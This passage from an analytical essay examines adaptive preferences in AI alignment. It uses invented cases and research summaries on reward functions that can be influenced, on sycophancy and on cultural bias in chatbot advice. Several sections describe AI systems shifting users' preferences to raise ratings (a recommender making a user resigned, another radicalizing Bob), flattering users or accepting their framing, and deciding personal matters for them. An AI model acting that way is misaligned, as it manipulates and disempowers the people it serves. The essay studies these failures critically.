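| If she clicks on 30% of them | 2 | 3 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| If she clicks on only 10% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the mistake corrects itself, and within two months Tess sees more well-paid adverts than a new user would. In the second row, after a year of seeing no well-paid jobs, she has concluded that they aren't for her and lost interest, much as Elster's fox did. The recommender's guess has become roughly correct, because she is now less interested in well-paid jobs than in the others, so an engineer who checked its predictions against her clicks would find nothing wrong.

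Ratings have a similar weakness. Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then rewarding the chatbot for the kind of answer people pick. If both answers to a girl like Esther assume that she will leave school to marry, the rater's choice can't show whether a third answer, about schools that accept married girls, would have been better.

### Why some researchers reject preferences as the target

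AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Tan and colleagues call the dominant approach "preferentist", a term they take from Baber, whose defence of preference-based theories came up earlier. They attribute four theses to it:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
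- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Tan and colleagues answer the first thesis by arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Tess might ignore a management job because she wants her evenings free, or because she thinks the interviewers would laugh at her. Her clicks would be the same, but only the second reason suggests adaptation. Behaviour also fits many combinations of preferences and errors, and even the absurd theory that people try to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

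Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and negotiated by the people affected. This would let a job site's designers ask what a good careers adviser owes Tess, which is a better question than what she will click on. But it has the same problem that Robeyns found in discourse ethics. If everyone negotiating the standards has learned to expect little, they may agree that a good adviser doesn't raise people's hopes.

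Tan and others extended the idea in 2025 in a proposal called full-stack alignment, which covers institutions as well as AI systems and represents values in more detail than a list of preferences can. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider the proposal largely descriptive because it does not explain how to train or control a system to meet the standards.

### Which Tess should count

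Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers usually describe an AI system's task with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for what each action leads to, and one fixed reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which covers her beliefs, her emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change her state. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every state she could reach.

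In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. By his original standards, the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standards each further exposure scores +100. A system that maximizes his total score, judging each exposure by his standards at the time, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

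Tess's case also needs only two states and two actions. She is either hopeful or resigned, and the site either shows well-paid jobs or hides them. These invented numbers are her ratings of one week on the site.

| | Site shows well-paid jobs | Site hides them |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful Tess | 6 | 2 |
| Resigned Tess | 3 | 8 |

Hopeful Tess never rates a week above 6 because applying for good jobs brings rejection letters. Resigned Tess is happiest when nothing reminds her of what she has given up. A week of seeing well-paid jobs makes her hopeful the following week, and a week without them makes her resigned. These are the totals over four weeks:

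| Tess at the start | Ratings that count | Always show | Always hide | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | Her ratings at the start | 24 | 8 | Show |
| Hopeful | Her ratings each week | 24 | 26 | Hide |
| Resigned | Her ratings at the start | 12 | 32 | Hide |
| Resigned | Her ratings each week | 21 | 32 | Hide |

If Tess starts out hopeful and the site goes by her rating each week, hiding the jobs scores 2 in the first week and 8 in each of the next three. That totals 26, compared with 24 for four weeks at 6, so the site would make Tess resigned because resigned people give higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize clicks over time work in roughly this way.

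Using her initial ratings prevents this, but only if she starts out hopeful. If she is already resigned, the site will keep the jobs hidden however long it runs. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and think it could happen when developers first learn a person's preferences and then train a system to satisfy them. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have questioned them.

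So if Tess has already adapted, both methods lead to hiding the jobs. Only the ratings of a hopeful Tess favour showing them, and a designer who uses those ratings needs a reason to choose them over the ratings Tess gives now.

That reason can't come from the ratings. If the adverts were for casinos, and "hopeful" meant hooked on gambling while "resigned" meant free of it, hiding the adverts would seem kind, even with exactly the same ratings. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Bob's story, which they can rewrite so that the influence seems desirable without changing the mathematics.

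Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and conclude that each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state the person could be in. For Tess, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the site already hides the jobs, it can't start showing them, because resigned Tess would rate that as worse. If it already shows them, it can't start hiding them, because hopeful Tess would rate that as worse. A shorter planning horizon helps in some cases. Over two weeks, a site that starts with hopeful Tess and goes by her weekly ratings would show her the jobs, since showing them scores 12 points and hiding them scores 10. But Carroll and colleagues warn that shortening the horizon can also create new incentives to influence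 people.

### Conditions on acceptable change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and ask which changes are acceptable. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's wellbeing over time, using its best estimate of what that is, but may only use policies that meet five conditions. The table applies the conditions to the two ways Tess could change.

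| Condition | Requirement | If the site makes her resigned | If the site makes her hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between layers of preference | Probably passes, since she stops wanting what she can't get | May fail, since new ambitions clash with old habits |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when she looks back at the end | Passes if she is content | Passes if she is glad |
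| Bounded influence | Small, gradual differences from what she would want under some baseline policy | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | No increase in the factual errors behind her preferences | Fails if she wrongly concludes that nobody would hire her | Passes if what she learns is true |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping her options open when her preferences are unclear | Fails if the system is unsure what she wants | Passes |

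The first two conditions, inner coherence and reflective endorsement, are little help in telling adaptation from growth. Inner coherence may even favour adaptation, since people who stop wanting things have less to be conflicted about. By contrast, the women in Andhra Pradesh became more discontented when they learned they were malnourished. Reflective endorsement has the problem that arose with the residential camp that taught Meena to be grateful, because a person who has thoroughly adapted will approve of the process that changed them.

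Bounded influence could detect Tess's adaptation if the baseline were a site that showed everyone the same jobs. If the baseline is the site as it was, with its filter, her resignation doesn't count as a change, and restoring her hope counts as influence to be limited. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing a policy's effects with those of not intervening is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination. Designers then have to decide how Tess should have been treated, which is a question about justice.

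Epistemic integrity handles Tess's case best, because her resignation rests partly on a factual mistake. But it wouldn't detect Jayamma's resignation, since she was right that the kiln didn't promote women. It also excludes moral disagreement, so it wouldn't apply to Esther's belief that wives shouldn't earn money. Empowerment protects Tess only if the system treats its estimate of her preferences as uncertain, and a recommender that has counted 500 rejections won't do that.

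The conditions could therefore distinguish adaptation from growth in Tess's case, but mainly if the designers already knew about the filter and thought it unfair. The framework also leaves open how to measure changes in preference and how much change to allow, and nobody can apply it to a real user until both are settled.

### Accepting a user's framing

A chatbot can influence a preference by going along with it. If a user wants to decline a promotion because she thinks such jobs are not for people like her, an assistant that drafts the letter without asking why she thinks so has accepted her framing.

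Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured how often language models accept a user's framing of a problem. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice about everyday dilemmas. They used another model to label the replies, having checked its judgments against human ones. The models accepted the user's framing in 88% of cases, while people who had answered the same questions accepted it in 60%.

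Accepting a person's framing is often right, since most people understand their own lives well enough to ask a sensible question. A second test is therefore more relevant to adaptation. It used 3,777 statements from an advice forum that rested on unsupported assumptions, such as that a partner didn't care. The models failed to challenge the assumption 86% of the time, ranging from 78% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 95% for GPT-5. The test had no human replies for comparison, and some posters' assumptions may have been correct.

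The habit is hard to remove. Cheng and colleagues trained a small model to stop accepting doubtful framings, with little effect. Asking GPT-4o to give two opposing perspectives worked much better, cutting its acceptance of the assumption-laden statements from 84% to 21%. However, users may not want a debate about a painful subject. The researchers also examined the human ratings that developers use in training. Raters significantly preferred answers that validated the user's feelings or avoided direct guidance, but showed no significant preference for answers that accepted the user's framing, so the ratings don't clearly encourage or discourage the habit.

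In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) put 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then asked "Are you sure?" They report that both models accepted the user's framing more often in the second reply. This matters for adaptation because a user who doubts her low expectations might ask the same question. But the measurement is shaky. They chose Claude 3 Haiku to score framing because it agreed best with human scorers, yet it still differed from them by more than 40 percentage points on some sets of follow-up replies.

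Researchers have paid less attention to this problem than to chatbots that agree with factual errors. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Of these, 44 covered open agreement with users' checkable mistakes, while only 16 covered subtler support for users' opinions, such as leaving out alternatives. Different tests can also give opposite results. One that challenged models' factual answers ranked Gemini the most sycophantic, while the ELEPHANT test ranked it the least.

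### Inauthentic judgments in 1.5 million conversations

Those studies used prompts that researchers had collected or written. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, over about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit those values.

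A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgments, it looked for users who let Claude decide what was right or what they deserved. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it on every case except the severe ones.

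Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for distorted value judgments. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds was much more common in some areas of life, reaching about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In typical severe cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners toxic or told them to leave.

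The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who expressed regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because they could be detected only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation.

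Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 other conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. For every kind of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that a user had made value judgments or acted in ways at odds with her values. People seem to like having Claude decide for them until they notice that they disagree with the decision. A developer who trained on their early approval would encourage the habit. Sharma and colleagues tested one scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

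### What entitles a classifier to call a judgment inauthentic

Under the classifier's instructions, only validating a user's own value judgments does not count as distortion. If the user who wants to decline the promotion says it would be wrong for someone like her to manage people, and the assistant agrees, the classifier should find no potential for distortion. If the assistant instead tells her that she deserves the job and must take it, the classifier may well find some, because claims about what a user deserves count as moral verdicts. One very confident verdict on a major decision can be enough for a "moderate" rating.

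This makes sense if the aim is to stop assistants from replacing people's values with their own. But the method treats the values a person brings to the conversation as authentic, including any that she adapted to her circumstances years earlier. A low rate of distortion therefore doesn't show that users' judgments are free of adaptation. It also can't show whether assistants reinforce adapted judgments by agreeing with them.

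The best evidence that a judgment was not a person's own is that she later disowns it. Some users who sent messages that Claude wrote for them later said things like "it wasn't me". Even this evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an assistant persuades Esther to put off her wedding and train as a nurse, and a week later she writes that she was not herself when she agreed. The assistant may have talked her out of something she deeply valued, or she may be feeling the guilt her upbringing taught her to feel whenever she put herself first. Friedman raised the same difficulty about the obedient wife who didn't want to wash the dishes.

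A transcript can be evidence that Esther let the assistant decide, or that she later regretted it. The classifier's designers need a theory of autonomy as well as the transcript to say that her judgment was inauthentic, and Frankfurt, Christman and Stoljar could disagree about whether it was, even after reading the same transcript.

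## Cultural bias when AI judges that a preference reflects oppression

Designers who agree on a theory of autonomy may still apply it unevenly, because people notice constraints more easily in other ways of life than in their own. A model with this bias treats an unfamiliar custom as evidence of oppression, a mistake Khader describes as confusing difference with deprivation. It also wrongly treats pressures its makers live with every day, such as beauty norms and overwork, as part of ordinary free choice.

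### An arranged marriage and a nose operation

Suppose Asha, in Jaipur, asks a chatbot to help her write to the family of a man her parents have chosen for her. Chloe, in Los Angeles, asks it to help her write to a surgeon about making her nose smaller. Each is 24, has wanted this since she was about 12, and has two sisters who did the same. Each expects people to think less of her if she doesn't go through with it, and each says nobody is forcing her.

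If the model asks Asha whether she is under pressure but gives Chloe a list of questions for the surgeon, it treats the same signs of adaptation differently. It could be consistent by asking both women about pressure or asking neither, and the comparison doesn't show which would be better. The cases also differ in other ways, since surgery carries medical risks and a marriage involves another person. A stricter test would keep the request the same and change only its description, for example from "I want an arranged marriage" to "my parents introduced me to a man and I want to marry him".

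The same method works for overwork. Suppose a lawyer in London wants to work eighty hours a week, like everyone at his firm, and a daughter-in-law in Lucknow wants to spend the same hours on housework, like every woman she knows. If a model's response to him contains tips on sleep and its response to her contains a question about whether she feels safe, that difference needs a justification.

Whether a practice looks "cultural" depends on the observer. *FanarGuard* (2025), which presents a moderation filter for Arabic language models, lists cosmetic surgery as a value-laden topic, along with polygamy and male guardianship laws.

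### Where the bias could come from

Language models first learn from existing writing, much of it from the internet. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) argues that they learned from this text a colonial pattern of granting agency to Western people and denying it to Eastern ones. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models use the word "traditional" disproportionately when they describe non-Western cultures. In a debate on women's dress that GPT-4o wrote for *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), the Western expert talks about autonomy, and the Arab expert talks about shame and dishonour. The debate format includes a "stereotyped" side, so it probably exaggerates what the model would write unprompted.

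These examples fit the theory, but later stages of training could also have produced them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides better evidence. It studied reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, and found that their scores depended partly on which language model they were built from. More data from human raters narrowed the differences, but the biases were hard to remove.

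Developers train the model on example answers and human ratings. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, who don't represent the world's population.

Training can amplify an imbalance in this data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on answers to American survey questions that divided two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. When one group supplied most of the answers, the models sided with it even more often than its share would predict, at least on questions covered in training. Letting the models reason before they answered greatly reduced the effect. If the same thing happens with advice, and most of the example replies to women like Asha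 ask about pressure, the model may learn to ask nearly all such women about it.

Researchers disagree about which training stage matters most. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers generally sets a model's values and that training on ratings afterwards rarely changes them. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also suggests that bias is more likely to come from these stages than from the original training text, because developers are unlikely to have skewed so much text on purpose. That argument is weak because text can be skewed unintentionally.

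**Written principles.** Some developers train models to follow a written document. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces the first constitution for Anthropic's Claude, from 2023, to sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, favours broad values such as wisdom over strict rules. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* criticises how seldom the public helps to write such documents, and found only one attempt at wider participation, which included only Americans. This is good evidence about who writes the principles, but it doesn't show that different authors would have produced different advice for Asha.

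*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments change with the language of the question, but only partly match the values of that language's speakers.

There is experimental evidence that training text, example answers and language affect a model's values. Written principles plausibly affect them too, but this is still mostly untested. None of these experiments tested whether a model wrongly judges that a user's preference reflects oppression.

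### Advice for people from different countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) came closer to testing for this bias by asking models for personal advice. The study put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in English or a local language, sometimes adding a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

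The main result comes from comparing these scores with answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers from the same country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes.

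These gaps are hard to trust. A 3 from the scoring models may not mean the same as a 3 calculated from a survey. The study also seems to have used the wrong survey questions. It uses question 75 to measure attitudes to women's careers and question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but in the survey's own questionnaire, question 75 is about confidence in universities and question 45 is about respect for authority.

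The scores for the advice itself don't depend on the survey. These are the averages for prompts in English:

| Country the user mentions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.23 |
| Germany | 4.40 |
| Nigeria | 3.78 |
| Japan | 3.50 |
| India | 3.05 |

A single sentence about India moved the advice more than a point towards family and community. The scoring models were given each user's country, which could have influenced their scores but probably had little effect. Replies to the same English prompts with no country mentioned scored 4.17 when the models were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when told the user was American.

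Language had a smaller effect. Among users who named their country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. At most one of these shifts can bring the advice closer to what the users want.

The dilemmas also leave out people like Asha. The user in the arranged-marriage dilemma feels no connection to the man, and the user whose husband expects her to stop working says she doesn't want to give up her career. When a model tells them to put themselves first, it supports what they already want. The study therefore shows that models tend to side with people who resist their families, but not what models would tell a woman who agrees with hers.

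The models were much more cautious about bosses, tending to advise deference when an employee was certain that a manager's decision was wrong. *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026), a summary of doctoral research presented at the AAMAS conference, describes a similar pattern. The research tests whether models advise people to conform, assert themselves or compromise when their own judgment conflicts with an authority, an obligation or a social norm. The models it tested usually recommended compromise, but they pushed people in less powerful roles towards negotiated deference and gave people in more powerful roles more support for asserting themselves. The summary doesn't give the size of the difference.

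This advice may often be sensible, but it could also teach people with little power to expect little. Another part of the research adds identity details to a story one at a time, so that a colleague who misses deadlines becomes "she" and then a 62-year-old woman. These details changed how models judged and described the person. Ghanbari Haez also plans to compare English, Italian and Persian but has not yet reported results for that comparison.

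Models may also be too accepting of familiar relationship problems. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared their advice with an online community's. Community members told people "you can leave", while the models more often responded with lines like "you deserve a partner who respects you" and then suggested a conversation about boundaries or couples counselling. Strangers who hear one side of a story may be too quick to recommend leaving, so the community is not a neutral standard.

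Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested two ways of adapting advice to a language. They gave 600 questions from an English-language forum to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, the model read and answered the question in one of twelve other languages. In the other, it answered in English while posing as a native speaker of that language. The models also had to choose one of three courses of action.

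| | English | Another language | Posing as a native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Try a less direct approach | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

The pose moved the advice only part of the way from English. It also made replies sound warmer but less concrete, and less helpful for planning. Won and Hu didn't ask speakers of these languages what they would advise, so the study can't show which version suits them better.

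### How stable the measurements are

All these results might depend on how the researchers asked their questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A researcher who reversed the options could therefore mistake the effect for a cultural difference.

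They found the same problem when models made decisions instead of answering a survey. The models compared job applicants' cover letters, which had been rewritten to express opposite values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the models' role, such as from hiring manager to career coach, also changed their preferences on three dimensions, including individualism.

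Two further tests are relevant to Asha's case. Knowing which countries resemble each other on one or two cultural dimensions barely helped predict which resemble each other on the rest, whether the answers came from models or people. So a model that favours independence in marriage may not favour it in caring for parents. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers differed from human answers, on average, 6.14 times as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from each other. A prompt they optimized using human answers reduced this to 1.94 times.

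They also re-examined a well-known claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model ranked countries when it had to choose, but it answered that it had no preference in every comparison that allowed that answer.

This is a reason to doubt any confident statement that a model "has" the values of a particular country. The objection is weaker against Won and Hu, who repeated part of their study with two other descriptions of the native speaker and a different scoring model, and found mostly the same differences. It is stronger against Jeripity Venkata, who used only one wording for each dilemma.

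Khan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, mostly with rating scales, and accept that measurements may be stable in some narrower settings. But newer models can give different answers to the same question. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten models each survey question twenty times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 to 15%.

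Unstable judgments are still a problem for users. If a model's answers cast doubt on Asha's marriage when she calls it "arranged" but not when she says that her parents introduced her to her husband, she gets worse help because of her wording, even though the answers may reflect no consistent view of Indian marriages.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a model flags some users' preferences as shaped by oppression. The rates here are illustrative. In each of two groups of 1,000 users, 10% have adapted preferences, and the model detects 80% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of the other users in the group whose way of life is familiar to it, and 20% in the group whose way of life is unfamiliar.

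| | Familiar group | Unfamiliar group |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted and flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Not adapted but flagged | 45 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| All flags | 125 | 260 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 31% |

Most of the users flagged in the unfamiliar group would not have an adapted preference. An audit would miss this bias if it measured only the share of adapted preferences the model caught, which would be 80% for both groups.

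The model's flags would be right more often if adaptation were more common in the unfamiliar group. If 30% of the group had adapted preferences, the model would flag 240 users correctly and 140 wrongly, so 63% of its flags would be right. But nobody has measured how common adaptation is among a chatbot's users, and a developer who assumes that unfamiliar lives are usually oppressed is relying on the bias in question.

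The opposite mistake would lower the detection rate in the familiar group. If the model detected only 30 of that group's 100 adapted preferences, it would miss the other 70, which might include Chloe's.

*Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) found that AI models over-flag in a related task, detecting stereotypes in statements. They flagged too many in all three contexts tested, American, Dutch and Chinese, partly because they gave generic answers that ignored the culture, especially when the prompt was in English.

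The harm depends on what happens after the AI flags a preference. Meena's case used invented thresholds of 20% for mentioning anaemia and 75% for making her eat. By those thresholds, a flag in either group could justify offering information, but not acting against the user's wishes.

### Dissenters within a culture

A developer could try to prevent false alarms by telling the model to respect the user's culture. Suppose Asha's cousin Nila writes that her parents have chosen a husband for her too, but she doesn't want to marry him. If the model defines her culture by what most families in Jaipur approve of, or by what their elders say, it will urge her to accept him. But Nila belongs to the culture as much as her parents do, and people argue about their own customs, as the Pirzadi women do when they complain about the burqa.

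Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, found some evidence of this danger. They gave survey questions to five older models and checked the answers against human rights charters. Models that answered less like people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated the charters, especially on gender. Some models agreed, for example, that "a husband should always know where his wife is".

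Some of the charters came from Asia, the Arab world and Africa, so the researchers weren't judging these answers only by Western standards. But five models are too few to show that cultural variety caused the difference, since the models also differed in age, size and quality.

Using a model built for the user's country doesn't necessarily help dissenters. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of caste bias in matchmaking, asked several models, including one made for India, to judge possible marriages by social approval, cultural fit and how long they would last. Where families disapprove of marriages between castes, a model that accurately predicts their disapproval and presents the prediction as advice can help keep the castes apart.

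The hardest case is a user who asks for help giving in. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) presents a woman whose partner tracks her phone. She asks for help with a letter in which she takes the blame for resisting and promises to keep sharing her location. The study gave this request to seven AI systems in nine languages to see whether the response depends on how much text exists in the language or on how far its speakers recognize such control as violence. Respect for local custom would be a poor reason to help her more readily in one language than in another, but a flat refusal could also hurt her if she needs the letter to stay safe that night.

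Asking communities what they want is better than guessing, but Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that participation depends on a society's existing institutions and could make inequality worse. For example, a developer might consult the elders of Nila's community because they are easy to contact, but those elders are her father's friends.

### Whether adapting to the user removes the bias

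*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five models' survey answers favoured the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that a simple prompt could make them reproduce other countries' values much better. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) was less encouraging, finding that models' portraits of different countries were all near the middle of most scales, far from the survey results.

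A model that describes a country accurately can still be wrong about a person who lives there. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models details such as the age, education and continent of 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. The models then answered 55 of the survey's questions for each person. Adding the profile raised the correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the person's own from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of people, its answers were closer to the middle of their demographic group than their own answers were. The researchers would expect about 50% if the answers had come from another member of the group.

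A group's typical answer is a sensible guess when a model knows nothing else about someone, but it is least accurate for people who, like Nila, differ most from their group. When GPT-5.1 received a conversation instead of a profile, the 80.8% fell to 32.4%. The correlation also fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, so the model's answers became less stereotyped but no more accurate. Most of these conversations were simulated.

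A person's country is also only part of their background. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers agreed more with those of richer and better-educated people. Country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as fifteen social characteristics combined, and country and those characteristics together explained much more than either alone. A model's answers may therefore reflect the views of a cleaner in Los Angeles nearly as poorly as they reflect Asha's.

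Wang, Beeghly and colleagues found in *Personalization Double Binds* that, among American users, Black people and women wanted more personalization based on identity than white people and men did, but also worried more about stereotypes. In 2025, the researchers asked 800 people to put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and found little personalization by race or gender. For example, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people. When its answers did seem tailored to a user's identity, they often got that identity wrong. It recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom said they were queer men.

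Adapting a model to a culture can replace one bias with another. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) notes that a model told to speak for a group may give only the group's average view or repeat outsiders' stereotypes of it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models playing Middle Eastern characters tended to equate being Middle Eastern with being religious. Presenting the character's identity through an interview rather than a label reduced such stereotypes.

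With a real user, a model can do the equivalent by asking questions. It learns very little about Asha's marriage from "I am from India." It would learn much more by asking how she came to like the man and what would happen if she changed her mind. It could ask Chloe similar questions about her nose.

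## When an AI could legitimately discount a preference

If a chatbot asked Asha how she came to like the man, it would still have to decide how much weight to give her answer. Meena's doctor has tested her blood and her friend has known her for years, so each has some grounds to question what she says she wants. An AI adviser's grounds are weaker in some ways and stronger in others.

### The AI adviser's position

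A chatbot with a long memory may have information that a user has told nobody else. It can also draw on general knowledge that her friends lack, such as the symptoms of anaemia or the law on equal pay. For questions of fact, this supports step 3 of the four-step argument, that an outsider has better evidence. But nearly all the chatbot's information about her own life comes from her. Meena wouldn't think to mention that her parents fed her brothers first if she assumed every family did the same. A friend who ate at the house once would have seen this, but it could be missing from a thousand conversations with the chatbot, even though it is the detail that matters most for step 1.

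A chatbot that misjudges Meena will repeat the mistake with everyone like her, whereas a friend with the same bias misleads only her, and her other friends may disagree. The chatbot's advice also becomes part of the conditions that shape what people want. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people ask language models subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, the habit grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The study found similar trends in 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware of the habit and unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. Fifty-two volunteers can't represent everyone, but their lack of awareness matters for step 4, because people can't easily resist an influence they haven't noticed.

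The charity in Esther's town could follow Khader's advice to change bad conditions by paying for apprenticeships. A chatbot can tell Esther that apprenticeships exist and help her apply, but it can't create one. It can work mostly on her attitude, so it is badly placed to help when step 1 reveals a shortage of jobs, and it may treat the shortage as a lack of confidence.

The company behind the chatbot also has its own interests, which pull in two directions. It gains when users come back, and users tend to like having Claude decide for them, at least until they regret it. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) reports that the potential for such harm appears to be increasing. A company also wants to avoid lawsuits. A since-replaced version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, which might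 make a chatbot too quick to send a user to a counsellor. So step 3 needs more than knowledge, because an adviser with better evidence may still not use it for her benefit.

### What developers instruct

In August 2025, OpenAI said that if a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons rather than give her an answer. This protects her from a verdict based on one side of the story, but the choice of questions can still steer her.

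In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it did so because models are taking more consequential actions and therefore need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

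OpenAI warns of two opposite failures in the passage most relevant to adaptive preferences, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases the user didn't foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and raise this with her when appropriate. But it must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

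In the terms used for Meena, this lets a model discount a preference enough to ask about it, but not override it. It also deals with hypothetical consent, since the model can ask the user whether she agrees. OpenAI's example, someone who might regret sending an angry email, is an easy case because most people can recognise their own temper by the next morning. A woman who has spent twenty years thinking that management is not for her may never regret it. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

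Anthropic takes a broadly similar position in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026. It asks Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, and describes paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. If a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should generally err on the side of her autonomy. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. This last standard has the weakness that critics found in Frankfurt's and Christman's theories, which is that a thorough enough upbringing also shapes how a person reflects.

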